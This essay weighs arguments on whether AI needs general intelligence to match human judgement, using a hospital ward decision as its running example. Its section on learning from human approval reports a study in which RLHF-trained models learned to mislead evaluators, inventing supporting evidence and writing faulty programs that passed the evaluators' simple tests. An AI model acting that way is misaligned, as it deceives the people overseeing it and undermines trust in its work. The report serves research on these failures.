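Better memory doesn't always help this much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version that showed the boxes as a picture. Adding text to the picture raised GPT-5's score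 from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text added no information to the picture and the record of moves. The models struggled to use information they already had, which more storage would not have fixed. Offering notes and hints on the study's tests had mixed effects. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may read pictures better.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that a model needs outside machinery to check its claims, keep track of earlier conclusions and decide what it may do. On a benchmark of causal reasoning, leading models score at least 96% on questions about which things tend to occur together, but between 20% and 75% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The gap is wider for more capable models. The paper predicts that no model will narrow the gap to within 10 points through greater size or more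 reinforcement learning alone, and that adding a coordination layer to an unchanged model will close most of it.

This prediction matters for judgement because managers constantly have to ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether young families would have left even if the ward had stayed open. If the prediction is right, the remaining obstacle is engineering around existing models. A checking system still needs criteria, though. Software can verify that a plan obeys employment law, but it can't verify that the plan strikes a fair balance between safety and cost unless someone has defined a fair balance.

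### Whether test scores rise together

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

They first put all the scores on a common scale, so that every test has a variance, or spread, of 1. Five tests then have a total variance of 5. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of this variance as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. If every pair of the K tests has the same positive correlation r, the component's share of the variance is:

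(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For five tests, the first component's share of the variance is 20% when the tests are unrelated (r = 0) and 100% when they always rank models identically (r = 1). In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five tests in his main set, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores, far more than in people's.

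Much of that is an effect of time, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Krakauer removed this effect by measuring how far each model was above or below the level expected for its release date. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%. He also looked at models from shorter periods, in which time matters less.

| Models compared on the five tests | Number of models | Share of variance |
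| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of G, his name for the factor in AI. At first, companies all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data. Later they began to specialise, for instance in code or long chains of reasoning. On a set of four tests, the share dropped to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards.

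The fall is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 64% comes from only four models, and the shorter periods in the table have seven each, so one unusual model could change the trend. A second factor, which would be a sign of real specialisation, did not pass Krakauer's statistical test in any group large enough for him to run it. He also emphasises a change in the factor's direction when the model DeepSeek V3 enters the data, but the change is 6.4 degrees, which leaves the weightings almost identical.

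Krakauer then subtracted the factor from the scores. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He reads this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the arithmetic alone would produce an average close to that. Since the five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, the five remainders add up to roughly zero for each model. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive may mean more. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

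Larger studies support the existence of a strong common factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Krakauer gives their sample as 591 models. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what they had measured. Models may do well across many tests because they were trained on the same internet text, or because companies prepare them for the same tests, and neither explanation requires a common underlying ability.

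The common factor gives the precondition claim some support. If good judgement turned out to correlate with other abilities, a model that judged well would usually be good at most other things too. But a correlation among similarly built models can't rule out a different design with one strong skill. The five tests in Krakauer's main set also have known answers or automatic checks, so their common factor might have little to do with decisions where people disagree about what success is. Even if the factor is strong, every model in the sample could still be bad at those decisions.

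### The case against narrow progress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, compared AI researchers to someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who can report steady progress but will never get there. Critics still repeat the comparison. Dreyfus thought that researchers kept treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. Erik Larson, a computer scientist, similarly argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that success on narrow tasks brings no progress towards general intelligence, because narrow systems succeed by exploiting whatever makes their particular task easy. His main reason concerns abduction.

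Both were right about chess, where decades of work produced only better chess programs. Text prediction fits Larson's view much less well, since training on that one task produced systems that could translate, write code and summarise contracts, and larger models generally did all of these better. A defender of Larson could reply that people do all of these things in writing, and that text prediction is just a very tall tree. That may be so, but then the comparison with climbing a tree can no longer be used to predict where progress will stop. It implies only that progress might stop somewhere, which is true of any method.

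Goldfeder and colleagues base their objection on mathematics and economics. The mathematical part is the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to all possible problems taken together. Suppose a hospital has records of a thousand patients and wants to predict whether the next one will return within a month, treating every possible pattern of outcomes as equally likely. For each pattern in which the next patient returns, there is another that matches all the records so far but in which the patient doesn't return. Every method is then right half the time, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the records suggest.

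No hospital is in that position, because patients resemble one another. The theorem applies equally to people and machines, and people can run hospitals, so it doesn't by itself rule out a machine doing the same.

The economic part of the objection is that animals do better when they adapt to one environment and firms do better when they concentrate on one market, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same of AI systems. This assumes that tasks compete for resources. They often do, as with the coding model that lost 23 points outside its field. But practice at one task can also help with another, as chat practice helped with mathematics, and a general-purpose model came first in the 2025 translation competition. If specialists do perform best, that also undermines the precondition claim, because the best system for deciding about hospital wards would be a specialist in such decisions.

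Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. By that standard, current models are a long way from AGI, however many tasks they can do.

Bach's point is about how efficiently a system learns, while the precondition claim is about how well it decides. A manager who took forty years to learn the job may still be excellent at it. But efficiency matters more in unstructured domains because they offer so few examples. Perhaps only a handful of towns have faced anything like this hospital's choice, and more computing won't produce more examples. The usual reply is that a model is trained once on text from the internet and can then learn new tasks from a few lines of a prompt, much as an experienced manager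 learns a new hospital quickly. It is still unclear how well this works for decisions like the one about the ward.

Ben Goertzel, another veteran of AGI research, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did only what he could have done himself, though faster. He meant this as a reason to doubt that AGI had arrived. Matching people is a lower standard, and a system that could do what Goertzel does would match most people.

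### Results that would count against each side

Larson's position would look much stronger if scores on checkable tasks kept rising for several years while experienced graders, who didn't know who wrote what, saw no improvement in open-ended work. It would look weaker if models kept getting better at kinds of decisions that nobody had trained them to make. Researchers could also use the general factor to test this, by adding difficult management cases, graded by experts, to the usual benchmarks and checking whether the grades rise with the other scores after removing the time trend.

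To test the patchwork hypothesis fairly, researchers would give a network of specialist systems a whole problem, without dividing it up first, and compare the result with that of a single broad model on the same budget. If the network succeeded only when a person or a broad model divided the problem, the case for building generality out of narrow parts would be much weaker.

A system that matched experienced managers at making decisions about hospital wards, but was poor at most other things, would refute the precondition claim, at least for that domain. If the only models that made good open-ended decisions were also good at nearly everything else, that would support the claim, but only weakly as long as companies train mainly broad models. Companies have little reason to build a specialist when a broad model can do the same job and many others, so the most direct test of the claim may be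 a long way off.

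## Arguments from reasoning: hypotheses, relevance and tacit knowledge

A model could know something about every subject and still lack a kind of reasoning that good decisions depend on. Critics of AI have suggested that it might lack, for example, the ability to think up explanations, a sense of what is relevant, or know-how that nobody can put into words. If present methods can't produce one of these, a model with broader knowledge would still manage a hospital poorly.

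### Deduction, induction and abduction

Suppose the number of women booking to give birth at the hospital suddenly falls by a third. People might reason about this in three ways:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Rumours of closure drive patients away, and such a rumour is going round, so bookings will fall.
- **Induction** goes from cases to a rule. Bookings fell in six other towns where a rumour spread, so rumours of closure generally drive patients away.
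- **Abduction** goes from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. Bookings have fallen, and a rumour would account for that, so perhaps there is a rumour.

Unlike a deduction, an abduction can easily be wrong even if its premises are true, because the real cause might be a fault on the booking line. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its logical form. According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, most scholars think Peirce meant the invention of hypotheses. Later philosophers added a second stage, choosing the best hypothesis from those available.

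The second stage can be a matter of calculation. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, note that some philosophers regard it as an informal version of Bayes' theorem. For each explanation, the theorem multiplies how probable it was beforehand by how probable the evidence would be if it were true. Dividing each product by the total gives the new probabilities. With invented figures for the hospital:

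| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of such a fall if true | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumour of closure | 5% | 60% | 0.0300 | 52% |
| Fault on the booking line | 2% | 90% | 0.0180 | 31% |
| Ordinary variation | 93% | 1% | 0.0093 | 16% |

The theorem can't help with an explanation that nobody has put in the table, such as the possibility that the neighbouring hospital has started offering free taxis. Someone has to think of that explanation first. Peirce called this step abduction and described it as "the only logical operation which introduces any new ideas".

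### Larson's argument and the case about command

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argues that AI works by induction, while people make guesses informed by context and experience. A review published by the Independent Institute reduces the book's argument to three steps:

1. Human-level intelligence requires abduction.
2. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
3. Therefore, computers don't have human-level intelligence.

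Larson's conclusion follows only if computers can do only what people know how to program. That was roughly true of the older systems he discusses. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he dismisses attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to program abduction as a variant of deduction. But nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a face either, and trained networks recognise faces very well. So Larson's second premise could be true and his conclusion false.

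Hunter and Bowen, who say that Larson's book gave them the initial spark for their paper, rely on a claim about logic instead:

1. Command in war requires abduction.
2. Machine learning performs only induction.
3. More data or computing power can't turn induction into abduction.
4. Therefore, machine learning can't do what a commander does.

The first premise is plausible. A commander who finds an important bridge unguarded has to think of possible reasons, such as a retreat or a trap, before deciding whether to cross. But Hunter and Bowen seem to mean something broader by abduction. William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College extend the argument to generative AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute, where they quote Hunter and Bowen's definition of abductive logic as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". No form of logic can reveal something unknowable,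 so a human commander would have to guess too. The argument is stronger with Peirce's definition, and then it depends mainly on the second premise.

### Does inductive training produce only inductive systems?

The second premise rests on a confusion between how a network learns and what it can do afterwards. Training is inductive, because it adjusts the network's parameters to fit past examples, but the resulting program may work differently. A network trained on examples of addition can learn a procedure that correctly adds numbers it has never encountered, and applying that procedure is closer to deduction. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever worked for earlier generations, yet it produced brains capable of abduction.

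*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a language model generating text piece by piece can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, even before training, when the model's parameters are random. The paper concludes that the failures of trained models can't come from inherent limits on what they can compute. *Position* (2026) cautions that such results rely heavily on context management, which is control over what text the model receives at each step.

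If a computer program can do abduction, a language model can in principle do it too. This conclusion is weak, because a laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and that doesn't show it can make sound judgements about, say, the future of a maternity ward. The practical question is whether training produces a program that reasons well, which researchers can test directly.

### Tests of abduction in 2026

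Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. Some sets came in two versions, one in which the model chose an explanation from a list and one in which it produced its own. *Wiring the 'Why'* made a similar comparison for medical diagnosis.

| Problems | What the score measures | Choosing | Producing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
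| ART: what happened between two events in a story | Average of the systems tested | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE: causes of everyday events | Average of the systems tested | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| DDXPlus: diagnosing patients | Best model, correct disease among its top three | 98.7% | 63.0% |

In ART, models choose between two explanations, so they would be right about half the time if machine learning couldn't do abduction at all. The best model scored 94%. Hunter and Bowen's second premise is therefore false if abduction includes choosing explanations. Producing explanations is clearly harder for current models than choosing them, as one would expect from Larson's argument.

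Some of the gap comes from the marking. On ART and e-CARE, an AI judge compared each explanation with a reference answer, so a model could lose the point for an equally good explanation that differed from the reference. *Wiring the 'Why'* also compared models' explanations directly with human ones. GPT-5.4 won 71.3% of these comparisons on ART. On UNcommonsense, which asks for explanations of unlikely outcomes, it won 84.0% against the original human answers and 61.5% against an enhanced set. The gap in diagnosis is harder to attribute to marking, because a disease has an agreed name.

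The survey also pooled results from three earlier studies. The median score was about 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The models did worst on induction, which is some evidence against the view that AI does only induction. But the studies used different problems, and the induction problems may have been harder.

Models did much worse when the evidence arrived in stages. In one of the *AbductionBench* tasks, a model had to name the group behind a cyberattack. It received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and gave an answer after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group after every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. The best model was right 44% of the time, and the best score for finding the cause of failures in cloud computing systems was 10%.

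Sticking to a first explanation would be a serious weakness in a hospital manager. A manager who decides early on that births are falling because young families are leaving needs to notice any evidence against this in the school rolls. However, the cyberattack task had no human comparison, and many of the volunteers in Grisogono's review also stuck to their first explanations.

The results probably also understate what AI could do by late 2026. Salimi and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, and in multi-turn tasks they turned off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. Scores have also been rising quickly. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories, the best model scored 42.9% in the survey published in April and 73.3% in *AbductionBench* in November. The survey found that models scored below the human average on all four selection tasks for which it had human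 scores, but at least some of those comparisons may already be out of date.

Researchers have begun to train models directly for abduction. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reaching the right explanation, covering the evidence, and reasoning from the evidence to the explanation. The paper then tests the model on kinds of problems left out of training.

### Real abduction or a good imitation

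Floridi and colleagues accept that language models often produce sensible hypotheses but deny that this is abduction. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning might mention the battery and the thickened oil, then settle on the battery. They think it does so because it has learned how people write about car trouble, without understanding cars. They expect its answers to stop resembling abduction in unfamiliar cases. They also describe what they call over-abduction, in which a model offers an explanation when the right response would be that more information is needed.

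The precondition claim concerns how good the resulting decisions are, so it doesn't matter whether the process counts as "abduction". The prediction about unfamiliar cases is relevant, but the AI-generated proofs of late 2026 count against that prediction because nobody had written down the answers for a model to imitate. Over-abduction is also relevant, because a manager who always had a confident explanation for the fall in bookings would be worse than one who sometimes proposed investigating it.

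According to Floridi and colleagues, models can generate explanations but don't check them against reality unless engineers connect them to other systems, "which only proves the point". The need for that connection does prove the point about a model working alone, but the claim that AGI is a precondition covers every AI short of AGI, including a model that can ring the booking line to see whether it works. Omar and AlAhmad (2026), in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, similarly allow that AI can generate something like abductive hypotheses, but leave it to human communities to weigh the evidence and take responsibility. This is mostly a proposal about how institutions should use AI, and they didn't test whether a machine would weigh the evidence worse than people do.

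### Military writers who expect machines to win

Hunter and Bowen argued against optimists who expect AI to assist commanders or make their decisions for them. The dispute has continued, and the foreword to US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) says that advantage will come from well-designed combinations of people and machines, and that faster computation won't replace military judgement. Barry and Wilcox also want people to stay in charge of strategy, but they report that two colleagues, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, think human intuition will probably limit how much an army can gain from its machines.

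In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects an AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, followed by an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought". He compares the step from present AI to AGI with the step from atomic to thermonuclear weapons. Much of his evidence is how quickly AI has passed earlier barriers, such as its rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Such scores are weak evidence about strategy, because exam questions have known answers that no enemy is trying to change.

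Zweibelson describes existing AI as tied to narrow applications and expects the great change to come with AGI. His forecast is compatible with the claim that AGI is a precondition for matching human judgement in unstructured domains. He disagrees with Hunter and Bowen about whether a machine strategist is coming, but none of them expects it to be a narrow AI.

### The frame problem

Larson thinks of abduction partly as the ability to focus on what is relevant. Philosophers and computer scientists have worried about this ability since 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty in logic. If a program moves a patient to another bed, it must work out that the patient's location has changed but that the patient's blood type and the colour of the walls haven't. Stating all of this separately for 50 actions and 1,000 facts would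 take up to 50,000 statements, nearly all about things that stay the same. Logicians later found more concise ways to say that most things don't change.

Philosophers saw a more general problem behind the technical one. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts Daniel Dennett's story about it, in which a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while the robot is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still listing thousands of things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

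Jerry Fodor thought the problem of relevance was a deep barrier for any theory of general thought, because a fact from any subject might matter to any other. The bankruptcy of a bus company, for instance, could change the right decision about a maternity ward. Hubert Dreyfus argued that people's bodies, skills and concerns already make some things stand out, so they don't need to search through rules to find what matters. An experienced midwife who walks into a room notices at once that a woman has gone too quiet, without first considering the curtains and rejecting them.

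Together, these points suggest the following argument:

1. Good judgement requires picking out the few facts that matter from an unlimited number.
2. A computer can do this only by following rules about what is relevant.
3. Any such rule needs another rule to say when it applies, and so on without end.
4. Therefore, a computer can't have good judgement.

Language models make the second premise hard to defend, at least if "rules" means instructions that someone has written. For each new piece of text, a model gives every earlier piece a weight that determines how much it affects the result. No programmer decides that "toy box" should affect how a model translates "pen". Training adjusts the network until it produces useful weights, without the endless series of rules in the third premise. This process is closer to Dreyfus's description of skill than to the AI he criticised, although a model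 has no body and no concerns of its own.

Models still misjudge what is relevant. The interactive tasks in *AbductionBench* required them to ask questions or run tests before answering, and a judge marked whether each step was relevant to the correct answer. The share of relevant steps fell from 52% at the start to 25% by the end for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of the fall occurred because difficult cases lasted longer and so made up most of the later steps. Final answers were more often correct when the first question was relevant.

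Jev, the commercial decision model, scored 86.7% when choosing explanations for ART's very short stories, close to the best language models. But on True Detective's long mysteries, which have many clues to weigh, it scored 36.0%, about half the best language model's score.

Older, narrower systems failed in stranger ways. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes how marines fooled a human-movement detector by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. Nearly any human guard would have noticed a moving box. The essay also describes how an amateur beat a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones while distracting it in a corner. These cases suggest that judging relevance, like translation, takes broad knowledge of the world.

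The hospital's decision would test judgements of relevance in a way that most benchmarks don't. A model can weigh the facts in its brief, but the brief may not mention the bus company's troubles. A good manager would ask how families without cars get to the next town. Models were poor at choosing such questions in the interactive tasks, so this remains one of the better-supported doubts about current systems. But the doubt is about how well they judge relevance, whereas the frame problem was supposed to prove that they couldn't judge it at all.

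### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how, and few cyclists could describe how they keep their balance. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Bookkeeping follows rules that a programmer can write down, so computers did it early. Managing people or cleaning a hotel room depends on knowledge that workers can't fully state, so those jobs proved much harder to automate.

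As an argument about judgement, it goes like this:

1. Expert judgement depends on knowledge that experts can't state.
2. A computer can use only knowledge that somebody has stated.
3. Therefore, a computer can't match expert judgement.

The second premise is false of systems that learn from examples, though it fairly described most software when Polanyi wrote. Dawes's linear models showed this in 1979, because they learned how each judge weighed the evidence without anyone asking the judge to explain it. Language models have done the same on a much larger scale with grammar, tone and style, which native speakers use correctly but often can't explain. Autor himself pointed to machine learning as one way engineers were trying to overcome the paradox.

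Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, makes a narrower version of the argument. He says in the university's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that machine learning can beat people in confined, rule-governed settings, but can't discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as human brains do every day. Conversation is an open environment by most standards, and models have learned a great deal about how it works. Smith could fairly reply that conversation is unusual because people have written so much of it down.

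A machine can learn unstated knowledge only if it leaves a trace in the machine's data. The midwife may write in her notes that she called a doctor at 3.10 a.m. but not that the room had gone quiet. A model trained on the notes would learn when midwives call doctors but not what they notice before calling. Cameras and microphones could record some of this, and a chief executive's work leaves more of a written record than a midwife's. Barry and Wilcox quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who said that AI had managed nearly everything that requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. They apply this to soldiers moving on foot over rough ground, which they expect to be harder to automate than much headquarters work. If they are right, tacit knowledge is more of an obstacle to replacing infantry than to replacing staff officers.

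### Reckoning and judgement

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which computers do extremely well. It includes what both modern neural networks and older rule-based programs do. Judgement is a form of dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and suited to the situation. Smith argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to what judgement requires.

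1. Judgement requires ethical commitment and responsible action.
2. Present AI systems can calculate but have no such commitment.
3. Therefore, present AI systems don't have judgement.

This argument is valid, and its second premise may well be true. But the argument uses "judgement" to mean more than deciding what matters and what to do. A machine without commitment could still choose the same option for the ward as an excellent manager would, and give the same reasons. Like Lindsay's objection that computers don't care, the argument needs the further premise that such a machine will make worse decisions.

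That premise has some merit. A manager who cares what happens to the patients will check a suspicious figure in the brief, or refuse to decide until someone has driven the road in January. A system that only calculates may take the figure as given. Commitment would then affect what a system does, and researchers could test for that effect by planting errors in a brief and counting how many a model flags. If training made a model check as carefully as a conscientious manager, Brian Cantwell Smith could still deny that it had judgement, but its lack of commitment would no longer be a reason to expect worse decisions.

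A related argument is that computation alone can never produce human understanding. The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop makes this argument in a 2021 paper described in the Military Strategy Magazine essay. He concludes that AI will always be liable to egregious mistakes and unable to transfer knowledge smoothly between subjects. The essay's author is agnostic about this.

Bishop draws on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers are so good that people outside believe they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, yet the person in the room understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program understands no more than that person does. But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it can't show that a system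 without understanding will give worse ones, and Bishop's prediction about mistakes needs separate evidence.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

The most ambitious argument comes from Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

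1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model is possible for a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and rule out even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. If they are right, and matching human judgement in unstructured domains requires AGI, no machine will ever match it.

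In this argument, a complex system is something like the weather or the stock market. Its boundaries shift, its parts change their functions, and it never settles into a stable state. It is also chaotic, so small errors grow. If a forecast error doubles every two days, a 1% error reaches 100% in about 13 days. Measuring ten times more accurately delays this by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement adds only the same delay again. This is a good reason to doubt that more data will ever make long-range prediction of such systems reliable.

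Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a weak reason to doubt that machines can be intelligent. Against their first premise, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that AI researchers mostly want a machine that does what a mind does, and that it needn't copy how a brain does it. Against their third, he argues that they rule out only the kinds of mathematical model known today, without proving that there can't be others.

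The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) points out that emulating a system can mean either predicting what a particular one will do or producing a new one of the same kind. Nobody can predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore weeks from now, but a computer can easily simulate a realistic hurricane that never existed. An AGI would have to be a new example of an intelligent system, but it wouldn't have to predict any actual person's thoughts. In *AI without Fear*, Saba challenges the second premise by noting that people can build systems they can't model, such as programs that rewrite themselves as they run. Language models are another example, because their developers can't predict from equations what a model will write.

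Landgrebe and Smith's second argument, which Jonathan Simon calls the argument from coping, bears more directly on judgement. They argue that people live among complex systems and cope with them, whereas AI systems are only models of data, and no model of a complex system is good enough for coping. A hospital and its town would count as a complex system. Nobody can predict how many children the town will have in twenty years, because that depends on house prices, a factory's orders and the decisions of people who haven't yet met.

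The hospital's managers can't predict this either, so the argument counts against human judgement too. Jonathan Simon argues that either coping requires an accurate model of the whole system, in which case people don't cope, or rough and partly mistaken models are enough, and a machine can have those. Computer models of hurricanes, for example, are imperfect, but they are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Rapaport makes the same point about driving. To match a human driver, a self-driving car must have serious accidents no more often than people do, but it doesn't have to be provably safe.

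Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope by some means other than modelling. In a later essay, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they say that progress depends on flexible heuristics, rules of thumb that let people act on the world without a full description of it. A manager might close the ward for a six-month trial, keep the equipment, and see what happens. But such heuristics don't obviously require a brain. A language model can propose a trial closure, and an AI agent could monitor it. To exclude machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a computer can't acquire good heuristics, which doesn't follow from the impossibility of accurate prediction.

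The second edition of their book keeps the same core argument, but the evidence around it has changed. The first edition devoted a chapter to why machines would not master human language, and Rapaport quotes its claim that there is no distribution from which anyone could sample adequate training material for conversation. Language models trained on ordinary text now hold coherent conversations on almost any subject, and building them did not require an accurate model of a human brain. They still make mistakes that no careful speaker would make, so it is debatable whether they have "mastered" language, but they have come much further than the book's reasoning would have led anyone to expect.

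## Arguments from training: feedback, rewards and memory

Present training methods may not produce a computer that reasons well about open questions, even if such a computer is possible in principle. Language models improve fastest at tasks where a program can score millions of attempts, and they usually stop learning once a company releases them. A decision like the one about the maternity ward seems to require learning from a few ambiguous experiences over many years instead.

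### Learning from checked answers

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models. The Tulu 3 team used an automatic check in place of the usual reward model. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the aim of the training takes this simple form:

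J(θ) = E[r(o, a)]

θ stands for the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. The model writes an output o, and the checker compares it with a known answer a. If the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the model's chance of getting a typical question right. Training adjusts θ to make J as large as possible.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the steps in detail:

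1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward is above or below the average for the 16, and divides the difference by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the above-average answers a little more probable and the others a little less so.

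Suppose the question is how many midwives a rota needs, and four of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.6. The algorithm therefore pushes the model strongly towards answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

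DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had only been pretrained. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, yet the model began to write longer answers in which it checked its own work and tried other approaches. The training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

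### Why the recipe fails for the ward

A model could easily write 16 plans for the maternity ward, but no program can score them. The hospital could carry out one plan and see what happens, but that might take five years, and by then a factory closure or a new road might have changed the town more than the plan did. Because the other 15 plans would never get a reward, the algorithm couldn't tell whether the chosen plan was better or worse than the alternatives.

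Records of past closures would help a little. But hospitals that closed their wards probably differed from those that kept them open, so the selective labels problem from the bail study would apply here too. The records would also cover hundreds of cases at best, compared with DeepSeek's millions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that training a model on a task requires the task to be easy to repeat, as well as possible to check. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem from the same starting point, but nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which choices mattered. His main evidence is that models were slow to learn to use ordinary computer programs, even though it is easy to check results such as whether an online order went through.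 He blames this on the difficulty of running a thousand agents on a real shop's website.

Another partial explanation for that slow progress is poor perception, according to a researcher at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Patel himself expects companies to get round the problem by building copies of popular websites. But nobody can build an accurate copy of a town, so his point about elections and businesses also applies to the ward.

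The METR researcher adds that any task a program can grade can become a training environment. Companies can train models on tasks much like those in automatically marked tests, so high scores on these tests may overstate how well models do at other work. Models also need to be more reliable when their work is hard to check. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because nobody would catch its mistakes.

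### Asking people which answer is better

The oldest substitute for a checker is human opinion, which developers use to train a reward model. They can do this for any task on which people have opinions, including plans for a maternity ward. But a model trained with that reward model may learn to produce answers that look good to the raters, whether or not they are good.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on tasks with correct answers, so that they could compare approval with the truth. They gave people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each of its computer programs. Training for approval barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised approval by as much as 9.4 percentage points for the answers and 14.3 points for the programs.

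People also got worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for its answers. In programming, people usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. It learned to write faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' tests.

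These models were small and the evaluators were rushed, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in the best systems of late 2026. But hospital board members are often rushed too. If a board has one evening to read a forty-page paper, a model trained on the board's approval could learn to write papers whose flaws are hard to find in one evening.

### Rubrics and AI graders

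Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to grade answers. To make its R1 model better at general requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model choosing the better answer in each pair. R1's score on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3% during the training stage that used this reward model.

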